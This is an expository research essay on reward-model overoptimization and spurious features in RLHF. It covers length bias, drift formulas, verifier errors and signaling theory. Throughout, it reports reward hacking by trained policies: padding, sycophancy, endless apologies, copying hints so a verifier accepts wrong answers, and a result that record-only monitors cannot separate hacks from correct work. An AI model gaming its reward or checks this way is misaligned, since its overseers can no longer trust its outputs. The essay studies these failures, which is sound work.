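# Whether features a policy can cheaply inflate are spurious: optimization pressure as evidence about learned rewards

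## Learned rewards, spurious features and the claim under examination

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. Training needs scores for an enormous number of answers, and human judgement is slow and expensive, so developers first train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, then train the language model to score well with it. The predictions are imperfect, and training tends to exploit their errors, so answers get longer, more confident or more flattering without getting better. One proposal for spotting these errors is to look for properties of the answers that the language model can easily increase, on the theory that the scoring model is probably rewarding them by mistake.

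### From comparisons to a trained policy

The *policy* is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. The *reference policy* is the same model before reward training.

RLHF starts with paired comparisons, in which an annotator sees a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. These comparisons need not come from hired annotators. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) took 100,000 pairs from the Stack Exchange question sites and used upvotes to determine which answer counted as better.

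Developers then train the *reward model*, usually a language model that outputs a single number $R(x,y)$, the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)} + e^{R(x,y_2)}}$$

The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Equal scores give even odds. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters, $\theta$, to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. That amounts to minimizing a loss, which Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, write as

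$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(R_\theta(x,y_w) - R_\theta(x,y_\ell)\big)\big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_\ell$ is the rejected one, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the dataset, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the preferred answer's reward rises relative to the rejected answer's.

This formula uses only the differences between scores, not annotators' reasons for their choices. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions therefore explain the same comparisons, and that collecting more comparisons does not by itself remove the ambiguity. If the better answer in the data was usually also the longer one, a reward for quality and a reward for length fit the data almost equally well.

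In the last stage the policy trains against the reward model, to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[R(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the average score of the answers that the policy $\pi$ writes. The second is a penalty for departing from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$. This is the average, over answers written by $\pi$, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under $\pi$ and its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is zero when the two policies agree. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of divergence. The penalty is needed because the reward model learned from a limited set of answers, and its scores are least reliable on answers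 unlike those. *Optimization pressure* means how hard training pushes the policy towards higher reward. A small $\beta$ or a long training run makes it strong.

### An answer that grows longer without growing better

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. The reference policy answers in two sentences. After reward training, the policy restates the question, gives the same two sentences, adds a paragraph on why eggs are nutritious, and repeats the cooking time. The new answer is three times as long but no more useful to the user.

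A *feature* is a measurable property of an answer, such as its word count, the confidence it expresses or whether it is correct. A feature is *spurious* if the reward model gives a higher score when there is more of it, although changing it does not change true quality. A feature is *genuine* if increasing it raises true quality, at least over the range in question. In the egg example, lengthening "ten minutes" to say whether to start in cold or boiling water helps the cook, but adding the nutrition paragraph does not. Length can therefore be genuine over one range and spurious over the next, so a claim that it is either must specify the range. A test for spurious features should also catch those that lower quality, such as flattery that replaces a correction the user needed.

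Lamparth and colleagues give a stricter definition. A feature is spurious on a given distribution of answers if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and all other features are fixed. They add that length tends to count as relevant under this definition because it carries some information about quality.

Both definitions depend on "true quality". The *gold reference* is whatever people trust to measure it: human judgement, a verifier such as a set of software tests, or a stronger model used in place of either. Bukharin and colleagues use "gold" for the reward that human values would induce, and approximate that reward with human raters or a large language model.

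Singhal and colleagues tested how much of RLHF's apparent progress comes from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. On WebGPT, a set of open-domain questions, training lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments). When they compared answers of similar length before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. The figure was 27% on a dialogue dataset and 53% on Stack Exchange questions, so length explained less of the gain there. They then replaced the learned reward with one for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. On the dialogue dataset, the figures were 64% and 63%.

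That result may mean that longer answers really were better. Singhal and colleagues grant that length may be legitimate to optimize because it can go with informativeness. But the result may instead reflect a bias in the judge, since the comparisons came from simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models, which may themselves favor longer answers. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which presents a method for removing length bias, similarly ends by noting that people often do rate a thorough explanation above a vague one and that some prompts ask for detail.

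### Proxy and gold scores part company

Early experiments had already shown that optimizing a learned reward too far can make outputs worse. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), policies allowed to move further from the reference policy earned higher reward but wrote less natural text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people at first liked the summaries better as optimization increased, then liked them less, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

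Tracing that curve with human raters at every point is expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a model in place of the raters. This "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model along the way. They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

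At first the two scores rise together. Then the proxy score keeps climbing while the gold score flattens and falls. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they fitted the gold score with

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, different for each method (this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the penalty above). For best-of-*n* the gold score peaks exactly halfway to the distance at which the whole gain has gone. The formula also passed a real prediction test: they chose it on data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it held when they went to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. A larger policy did not widen the gap between proxy and gold.

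Gao and colleagues interpret the curves through Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Two of their examples concern length. In the first, longer answers are always better in the reward model's training data, so it scores length highly without limit, and the policy makes answers longer than is helpful. In the second, informativeness causes both length and quality, so adding words without information increases only length. They thought the fall in gold score came mainly from failures of the first kind, which occur outside the training data, because well-behaved independent random error would only slow the gold score's rise. They also mention that overlong answers had been a problem in their other experiments.

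The set-up has limits, most of which its designers acknowledge. The gold model stood in for human judges and belonged to the same family of models as the proxies, so its errors may overlap with theirs in ways that human errors would not. Nearly all the reinforcement learning runs used no KL penalty, and where they did use one, it acted like early stopping. KL divergence was also not a reliable way to compare the amount of optimization across methods, because reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-*n* for a comparable gain.

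Later work has repeated the pattern and complicated it. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), where a policy trains against checklists of criteria, the gold score on a set of medical questions peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined while the proxy score went on to 72%. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far the quantity of preference data limits the gain. Their theoretical bound on the gain in true reward grows as

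$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted divergence. On this account ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more units of divergence, and moving further than the data support risks overoptimization. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons fit the form well, though for the smallest proxy they could not tell it from a plain $\log M$. They selected among samples from the reference policy and did not train a new one.

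The rise and fall is not inevitable, either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample, a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. This proxy gives every answer the wrong score but ranks them all correctly, so picking the best of *n* by it does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the answers that optimization moves towards.

### Why a list of biases falls short

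The obvious remedy is to list the known biases and correct for each. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) starts from predefined biases, finds the neurons in the reward model whose activity tracks each one, and cancels their effect on the score. Such methods can work for the biases that are listed.

The list keeps growing, however. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, most of them near the state of the art, and found the familiar preferences for certain lengths, for agreeing with the user and for sounding confident. They also found two biases that nobody had characterized before, a sensitivity to the order in which answers appear and a sensitivity to the writing style of particular language models. Correcting for a known bias had side effects. On school mathematics problems, an older reward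 model favoured long-winded correct answers, but several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data against verbosity, penalized them, sometimes enough to prefer a concise wrong answer. Lamparth and colleagues found that a length penalty shortened a policy's answers but also made the policy overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

Some exploits are hard to anticipate. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that came to give apologies high scores, and a policy that apologized until training collapsed. Bukharin and colleagues deliberately trained a policy to find overrated answers, and it produced high-scoring responses with no punctuation and others with random text in the middle.

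Without starting from a list of candidates, *RewardExplainer* (2026) searches for features that a reward model favors. From 50 scored pairs of answers, it identifies six suspected spurious features, including redundant elaboration, prestigious language and quantified uncertainty. But a reward model might be right to favor quantified uncertainty, so finding what it rewards doesn't settle whether it should. *Let Samples Speak* (2025), on spurious correlations in machine learning generally, states that when the bias is unknown, "an assumption of bias is required". The idea that features are suspect if a policy can easily inflate them is an assumption of that kind.

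### Three versions of the claim

People state the idea loosely, and it covers three different claims:

- (A) A feature that rises under optimization is spurious.
- (B) A feature that rises at little cost is spurious.
- (C) A feature that rises while true quality does not is spurious.

Only C refers to true quality, so applying it requires a gold reference that remains trustworthy on the unusual answers an optimized policy writes. Applying A requires a batch of answers from the reference policy, another from the trained policy, and a way to count the feature in each. The change in the feature's average is the *feature drift*. B also requires a measure of how much divergence, reasoning effort or computation the policy used to raise the feature. A and B are attractive because they don't require anyone to judge whether an answer is good, and reward models exist because such judgements are expensive.

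C is close to the formal definitions of *reward hacking*, which is raising the proxy reward while true quality stays flat or falls. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if increasing its expected value can never decrease the expected true reward. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), hacking occurs when the optimized policy earns less true reward than the policy it started from. Neither definition can be stated without the true reward. But C is a little weaker than the definition of a spurious feature, because it compares two averages. If a policy becomes more accurate and more flattering at once, the gain and the loss can cancel, and C would then classify accuracy as spurious along with flattery.

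A fits poorly with the first half of the Gao curves, where the gold score is rising and some of the features that rise with it must be responsible. A seems to fit better with the results of *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning in which citations and legal jargon increased, the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 and the true reward stayed near zero. But the proxy there rewarded those surface features by design, so their rise was bound to look like evidence that they were spurious.

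B has the most appeal, and a similar claim has been published. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) says that verbosity and deferential formatting grow because producing them is "cheaper than improving latent reasoning", so optimization shifts probability towards them. This is a claim about why spurious features grow. B reverses it and infers that a feature is spurious if it is easy to increase, which does not follow. Even if most exploits are easy to produce, most easy changes could be harmless or even useful. How often an easily increased feature turns out to be spurious is an empirical question that the survey's explanation doesn't answer.

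## What a trained policy's drift reveals about its reward

How far a feature moves during reward training depends on how strongly the reward model rewards it and how easily the policy can change it. In a simplified model of training, a formula combines these two factors and does not include how much people value the feature. So claims A and B, which infer that a feature is spurious because it rose or because it rose easily, can be wrong even if the rise is measured perfectly.

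### How reward training reweights answers

If the policy could be any probability distribution over answers, the one that maximizes the KL-penalized training objective would be

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$, the average of $e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$ over the reference policy's answers, makes the probabilities sum to one. To check this, rearrange the objective. For every policy $\pi$ and each prompt,

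$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so no other policy does as well.

The optimal policy therefore multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score. If one answer scores two points more than another, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of about 7 when $\beta = 1$ and about 55 when $\beta = 0.5$. Two answers with equal scores keep their relative odds. An answer with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero, however high its score.

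The drift in any feature $g$ follows directly:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(g,\; e^{R/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{R/\beta}\big]}$$

The right side depends only on the reference policy's answers and their scores. Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026) prove an identity of this kind in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. A behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with the exponential weight among the reference policy's answers to a prompt. When optimization pressure is weak, the drift is roughly the covariance between the feature and the score, divided by $\beta$.

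For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the drift scales with $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of reference answers that have it. Suppose that agreeing with a user's mistake scores one point more than correcting it, and $\beta = 1$. If the reference policy agrees half the time, the optimal policy agrees 73% of the time, but if the reference policy agrees 1% of the time, the optimal policy agrees only 2.7% of the time. The reward model has the same bias in both cases, but the drift is 23 percentage points in the first and under 2 in the second.

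### The Gaussian case

The formula becomes simpler if the score depends on an answer only through a list of features $\phi$, with a fixed weight for each, so that $R = w^\top\phi$. Suppose also that the features of the reference policy's answers follow a joint normal distribution with mean $m$ and covariance matrix $S$. Multiplying that distribution by $e^{w^\top\phi/\beta}$ adds a linear term to the exponent, and completing the square gives

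$$-\tfrac12(\phi-m)^\top S^{-1}(\phi-m) + \tfrac{1}{\beta}w^\top\phi \;=\; -\tfrac12(\phi-m-\Delta)^\top S^{-1}(\phi-m-\Delta) + \text{constant}, \qquad \Delta = \frac{S\,w}{\beta}$$

The trained policy's features are again normally distributed with the same covariance, but their mean has shifted by $\Delta$. Lamparth and colleagues use this case in many of their examples.

The divergence that the policy gives up for this movement is $\tfrac12\Delta^\top S^{-1}\Delta$. For a single feature that is uncorrelated with the others and has variance $\sigma^2$, the weight $w$ produces a shift of $d = w\sigma^2/\beta$, and that shift costs

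$$\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The penalty for shifting a feature's average is small when the feature already varies a lot between reference answers, because many of those answers lie near the new average. The penalty grows with the square of the shift. At the optimum, it is exactly half the gain in proxy reward.

### Two worlds with the same trained policy

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and a reward model gives accuracy and length a weight of 0.5 each. The two features are uncorrelated in the reference policy's answers, where accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.4 and length, counted in tens of words, has a standard deviation of 2. Training then raises average accuracy by $0.5 \times 0.16 = 0.08$ and average length by $0.5 \times 4 = 2.0$, or twenty words. Length moves 25 times as far, despite having the same weight, because its variance is 25 times as large.

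The divergence used differs just as much, at 0.5 units for the shift in length and 0.02 for the shift in accuracy. Moving accuracy by 2.0 would have used 12.5 units. An observer who judged features by how far they drifted, or by how little divergence is needed to move them, would immediately suspect length.

Suppose people value accuracy at 0.5 per unit, as the reward model does, but we don't know how much they value length. In the first world they value length at 0, and in the second they value it at 0.5, which would make the reward model exactly right.

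| | People value length at 0 | People value length at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Drift in accuracy | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Drift in length | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Divergence from the reference policy | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Gain in proxy reward | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Gain in true reward | 0.04 | 1.04 |

In the first world, length is spurious and 96% of the proxy gain is illusory, while in the second, length is genuine and supplies 96% of the true gain. If people mildly disliked longer answers, at −0.1 per unit, the same trained policy would be worse than the reference policy by 0.16. Someone who could inspect the reward model, both policies and all their answers, but knew nothing about what people wanted, could not tell which of these worlds they were in.

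How far a feature drifts thus depends on its learned weight and on how easily the policy can change it, much as strategic agents in economic models choose which features to change by the ratio of weight to effort. Drift does not depend directly on the feature's true value. People's preferences can affect it only through the reward model, and the reason to examine drift is that this model may be wrong.

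The spurious shift in the first world doesn't directly reduce accuracy, which rises by 0.08 with or without it. But the shift accounts for nearly all the divergence from the reference policy. If the policy had diverged equally far by changing accuracy alone, accuracy would have risen by about 0.41, five times as much. A developer who stops training at a fixed divergence therefore gets less improvement because of a bias that looks harmless.

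### Drift in features that carry no reward

Off-diagonal entries in $S$ can also make a feature drift when its learned weight is zero. Suppose a third feature, expressed confidence, has a learned weight of zero, a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation of 0.5 with length. Its covariance with length is $0.5 \times 1 \times 2 = 1$, so training moves it by $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$, half a standard deviation. The policy sounds more confident because it now prefers longer answers, which tended to be more confident, so it would be wrong to conclude from the drift that the reward model rewards confidence.

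In the Gaussian case it's possible to undo this mixing. Solving the drift formula for the weights gives

$$w = \beta\, S^{-1}\Delta$$

Length has variance 4, confidence has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. Their drifts are 2.0 and 0.5. The formula correctly returns a weight of 0.5 for length and 0 for confidence. If $\beta$ is unknown, the formula still gives the relative sizes of the weights. But the list of features has to be complete. If the analyst leaves out length, the formula gives confidence a weight of 0.5 instead of 0. Even perfect recovery gives only the *learned* weights, which are identical in the two worlds.

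Correlations of this kind exist in real answers. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts whose writers had been judged at fault by other users. Responses that endorsed the writer were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A reward model that penalized length could therefore make endorsement more common without rewarding it.

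The length-penalty experiment by Lamparth and colleagues shows that pressure on one feature can move another. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. As the penalty rose from 0 to 8, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, while the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy fell from 56% to 41% on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, but did not change on multiple-choice questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the shift. Lamparth and colleagues think that penalizing length discourages hedging, which would make shorter answers sound surer. Flattery did not change significantly, even though it was linked with length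 in the Reddit responses.

### What training adds to an audit of the reward model

In the Gaussian case, one can recover the weights $w$ without training a policy, by scoring a fixed batch of reference answers and regressing the scores on the features. Training a policy reveals more than this static audit only where the idealization fails.

The recovery formula can fail when the reward is curved. Suppose the reward for length is $0.5\phi + 0.1\phi^2$, where $\phi$ is the difference from the reference average. A linear regression on reference answers still gives a weight of 0.5, because the squared term is uncorrelated with $\phi$. But the squared term makes the optimal policy's average length shift by 10 instead of 2, or a hundred words instead of twenty, and makes the variance in length five times as large. From that shift, the recovery formula gives a weight of 2.5. If the coefficient of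 the squared term exceeds 0.125, there is no optimal policy, because the exponential factor grows faster than the normal distribution falls off. Real answers have a maximum length, so a real policy would move towards that limit. Lamparth and colleagues analyse a curved reward of the same form and find the same kind of threshold.

Errors in the reward model come to matter more in the same way. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) studies a neural reward model that must discover which hidden direction in its inputs determines the true reward. The paper notes that a small average error on the reference policy's answers does not guarantee a good optimized policy, because the exponential reweighting magnifies errors where the reward is large. It also bounds the loss in true reward. Lowering $\beta$ brings the policy closer to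 the best answers but makes learning errors more harmful, so the analysis permits only a limited range of $\beta$. That range shrinks when an imperfect proxy is used to weight the training samples.

Static audits can miss such failures even for a bias that developers are already trying to fix. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published method that adjusts scores for length. Across all prompts together, it reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But optimization compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts four of the five adjusted reward models tended to score shorter answers higher. Three of these had a stronger length bias than before the adjustment. In one case, choosing the highest-scoring of several answers was 3.6 percentage points less accurate on school mathematics after the adjustment.

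They also prove that audit scores cannot always show whether a reward correction will work, even when the audit uses the true reward. Their proof gives four cases that differ only in the reference policy. The reward model, correction, true reward and audited answers are the same, so every audit score is the same too. In one case the correction works. In another it raises true quality but moves the policy towards a second spurious feature. In the other two it fails, either by substituting one bias for another or by removing something useful. The Gaussian formula explains how this can happen. Removing a length weight of $a$ changes the average of a genuine feature by $-ac/\beta$, where $c$ is that feature's covariance with length in the reference policy's answers. For example, accuracy falls if the longer reference answers were more accurate and rises if they were less accurate. An audit on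 other answers does not measure $c$.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that examining answers from the policies trained before and after the correction is enough to separate the four cases. But their procedure needs the true reward and a list of spurious features as inputs. Training produces only the answers, so someone still has to judge what the true reward is and which features are spurious.

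Training a policy is most clearly useful for revealing features that nobody listed. A regression can only assign weights to the properties an auditor thought to measure. Optimization searches over whole answers, so it can arrive at an apology on every prompt or a page without punctuation, as the policies in the previous section did, and a person can then read the result. In that sense, ordinary over-optimization is a weak attack on the reward model, because it finds some overrated answers without specifically looking for them.

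### When a verifier accepts wrong answers

Many developers now train models on automatic checks, such as a program's tests, instead of learned rewards. This approach, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), relies less on taste, but it can still reward errors, since a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse a verifier that gives every answer a reward of 1 or 0. They assume it accepts all correct answers and some incorrect ones, which they call hacks.

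The reweighting formula predicts that such a verifier is fairly benign. Correct answers and hacks get the same reward, so their relative odds stay the same for any given prompt. Both become more common as rejected answers become rarer, and correctness rises. But a real policy is a neural network whose parameters affect many answers at once, and training moves it in small steps. Moya and colleagues study what happens during training by modeling it as a continuous climb in the direction that raises acceptance fastest.

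Let $p$ be the probability that the verifier accepts an answer and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are hacks. Correctness is then $p(1-q)$. It falls while the reward rises if the increase in $q$ lowers it more than the increase in $p$ raises it. For example, if acceptance rises from 60% to 90% and the hacked share from 30% to 60%, correct answers fall from 42% to 36% of the total.

Whether the hacked share grows depends on how the three kinds of answer share parameters. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct answers, hacks and rejected answers. The log-odds of a hack among accepted answers, $z = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, change at the rate

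$$\dot z = p(1-p)\Big[\underbrace{(s_H - s_G)^\top(s_G - s_N)}_{\text{leakage from correctness}} + \underbrace{q\,\|s_H - s_G\|^2}_{\text{hack bias}}\Big]$$

Hack bias is never negative. Hacks contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to how common they are, so the more the policy hacks, the more this bias reinforces hacking. Leakage is positive when the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. Learning to write tidier code might do this if it helped programs that merely pass the tests more than programs that work. Leakage is negative when getting better at the task makes hacks less likely relative to correct answers, and if it is strong enough, it outweighs hack bias.

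In simulations on small artificial decision problems, the change in correctness during training depended on the share of accepted answers that were hacks at the start. At 10%, reward and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell. At 50%, it fell throughout the run.

Moya and colleagues then trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which those two digits were right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint earned the reward. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning with GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

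The researchers had taught the model the hack and put the material for it in every prompt, so the experiment gives little evidence about how often this happens elsewhere. But it shows how far a policy can depart from the reweighting formula, under which the correct answers would have become more common.

Moya and colleagues extend the two-worlds example to the whole course of training. They imagine a complete record of training that includes every prompt, answer and verifier label, along with the policy's parameters and gradients. They compare a world in which every accepted answer is correct with one in which some are hacks. Since the verifier behaves identically in both, the record has the same distribution in both, and no monitor that uses only the record can tell them apart. Even if we know that hacks exist, such a monitor can't reliably pick them out. For any accepted answer, there is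 some assignment of right and wrong, consistent with the verifier, under which the monitor errs at least half the time. No adjustment to training that relies only on the record can guarantee fewer hacks without a loss of correct answers.

The proof allows any assignment of correctness that fits the verifier's decisions, including implausible ones. A monitor that could do the digit replacement itself would catch the copied hints, but it would then be a gold reference, because it uses information about correctness from outside the record.

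In a second set of runs, an audit revealed whether some accepted answers were correct, and a correction pushed the policy away from the audited hacks. The correction left out any component that would have slowed the growth of acceptance. The model reached 97.2% correctness when the audit covered every accepted answer and 95.2% when it covered a random quarter of them. The theoretical guarantee requires audits to cover all hacks, so the second result is better than guaranteed. This may be partly because the hack, copying the hint, was so uniform that a few examples were enough to push against all the others.

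### Which gains in reward were hacks

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a judge model for the other side of the comparison. They trained versions of Qwen3-VL, which accepts images and text, with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. In the main task, the model saw a picture and a question and had to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. A 235-billion-parameter model from the same family judged the results but took no part in this training.

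They compared three rewards. The first scored only the output's form and strongly favoured refusal. The second also checked for keywords from a reference answer. The third added a keyword check that the answer mentioned what was in the picture, and a penalty for inventing things. The table gives the share of answers that the judge classified as hacks, on prompts that were clearly harmless or clearly risky.

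| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of output only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| With reference keywords | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| With keywords for the picture | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

The third reward used more information than the second and produced more hacking at every size, because a policy could satisfy it by naming objects without using them. On a separate chart-reading task, a language model checked the visual evidence instead, and the same addition reduced hacking from 10.0% to 8.5%. The tasks also differed, so the change of checker may not fully explain the reversal.

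To connect hacking with optimization, Yao and colleagues measured hacking again among only those prompts where the proxy scored the trained policy's answer above the starting model's. Hacks were more common in this group than overall for the smallest and largest models under each of the first two rewards. They conclude that training actively creates failures, but the result supports a weaker claim, that hacks are concentrated where the proxy reward rose. The measure does not check whether the starting model's answer was already a hack, so training may have only raised the score of some existing failures.

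The judge's ratings of quality are stronger evidence of harm. Under the first reward, the judge rated the 2B policy's answers an average of 0.98 points lower than the starting model's on a ten-point scale. It rated the 32B policy's answers an average of 0.64 points lower, and 54.9% of them were rated below the originals. Under the second reward, the average rating rose at every size, but even at 32B, 26.4% of answers got worse. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the judge belongs to the same model family as the policies and that no large panel of people checked its ratings, so the figures may include the judge's own biases.

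Refusals are easy to count, but in this task refusing was correct on risky prompts and a failure on harmless ones. A rise in the refusal rate could therefore be an improvement, a hack or some of each, so an outside judgement was necessary. Hacking was more common on prompts where the right decision was unclear. For the 2B policy under the first reward, the hacking rate was 48.1% on those prompts and 42.6% on the clear ones.

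The training algorithm also mattered, although the drift formula doesn't include it. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and took away 1 point for anything else. Across model sizes, hacking rates were 48% to 53% under GRPO and 67% to 68% under RLOO, another reinforcement-learning method. Under a third method, DAPO, the rate fell from 67.2% at 2B to 45.5% at 8B. They suggest that GRPO dilutes extreme rewards when it normalizes scores within each group of answers, which slows the policy's move towards the phrase. If so, how easily a feature rises depends on the training method as well as on how much the reference policy's answers already vary.

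## What it means for a feature to be cheap

Under Claim B, a feature is spurious if it rises at little cost. Applying the claim requires deciding what counts as a cost, who bears it and what to compare it with, since the same feature can be cheap by one measure and expensive by another. The informative comparison is between the costs of two ways of producing the same feature, although Claim B implies a comparison between different features.

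### Divergence, computation, effort and money

The training objective puts a price on KL divergence from the reference policy. Suppose that a share $p$ of the reference policy's answers to a prompt have a certain feature. Of all the policies that always produce the feature, the closest to the reference policy is the one that draws only from those answers, in their original proportions. Its divergence is

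$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = -\log p$$

A feature that appears in half the reference answers costs 0.69 units, and one that appears in one in a thousand costs 6.9. By this measure, a feature is cheap if the reference policy already produces it often, so a different starting model would give different costs.

Computation rises much faster as features get rarer. A developer who draws answers until the feature appears needs $1/p$ draws on average, which is two for the common feature and a thousand for the rare one. Once a policy has learned a feature through training, it produces that feature in every later answer without any search. Long answers also take more computation than short ones, but the developer supplies that computation, and it affects training only if the reward penalizes length.

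Reasoning effort is the work a policy must do before it can give an answer that earns the reward. Padding an answer takes many tokens but almost no reasoning, while the answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number that takes pages of working.

Researchers usually measure the cost of changing behaviour in money when they study people rather than models, because they can see how much they have to pay someone to act differently.

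None of these measures alone shows whether a feature correlates with quality. Economists who study signals compare a feature's cost to someone who has the trait it signals with its cost to someone who lacks that trait.

### Schooling as a signal

The standard model comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can see how much schooling an applicant has, but not how productive the applicant will be. In the version in the teaching slides *Spence's Job Market Signaling Model*, some workers have a productivity of 1 and others 2. An amount $y$ of schooling costs the less productive workers $y$ and the more productive ones $y/2$. Schooling does not make anyone more productive. The employer picks a level $y^*$ and pays a wage of 2 to anyone who reaches it and 1 to everyone else.

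Nobody gains from schooling beyond $y^*$ or from stopping partway, so each worker chooses between $y^*$ and none. The less productive workers stay out of school if

$$1 > 2 - y^*, \quad\text{that is, if } y^* > 1$$

and the more productive workers go to school if

$$2 - \frac{y^*}{2} > 1, \quad\text{that is, if } y^* < 2$$

Any required level of schooling between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups. At 1.5, a less productive worker would have 0.5 left after paying for school, so they do better with the basic wage of 1. A more productive worker would have 1.25 left, so they go to school. This confirms the employer's expectation that schooled workers are more productive.

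Schooling is informative because it costs some workers more than others. If every worker paid $y/2$, everyone would reach the level of 1.5, and if every worker paid $y$, nobody would. Employers would learn nothing from schooling in either case, even though it would cost twice as much in the second.

The signal can also cost its senders very little. Suppose the more productive workers paid only $y/100$. Any level between 1 and 100 would then separate the groups, and at a level of 1.01 the productive workers would pay about 0.01 for a signal that was still too expensive for the others to imitate.

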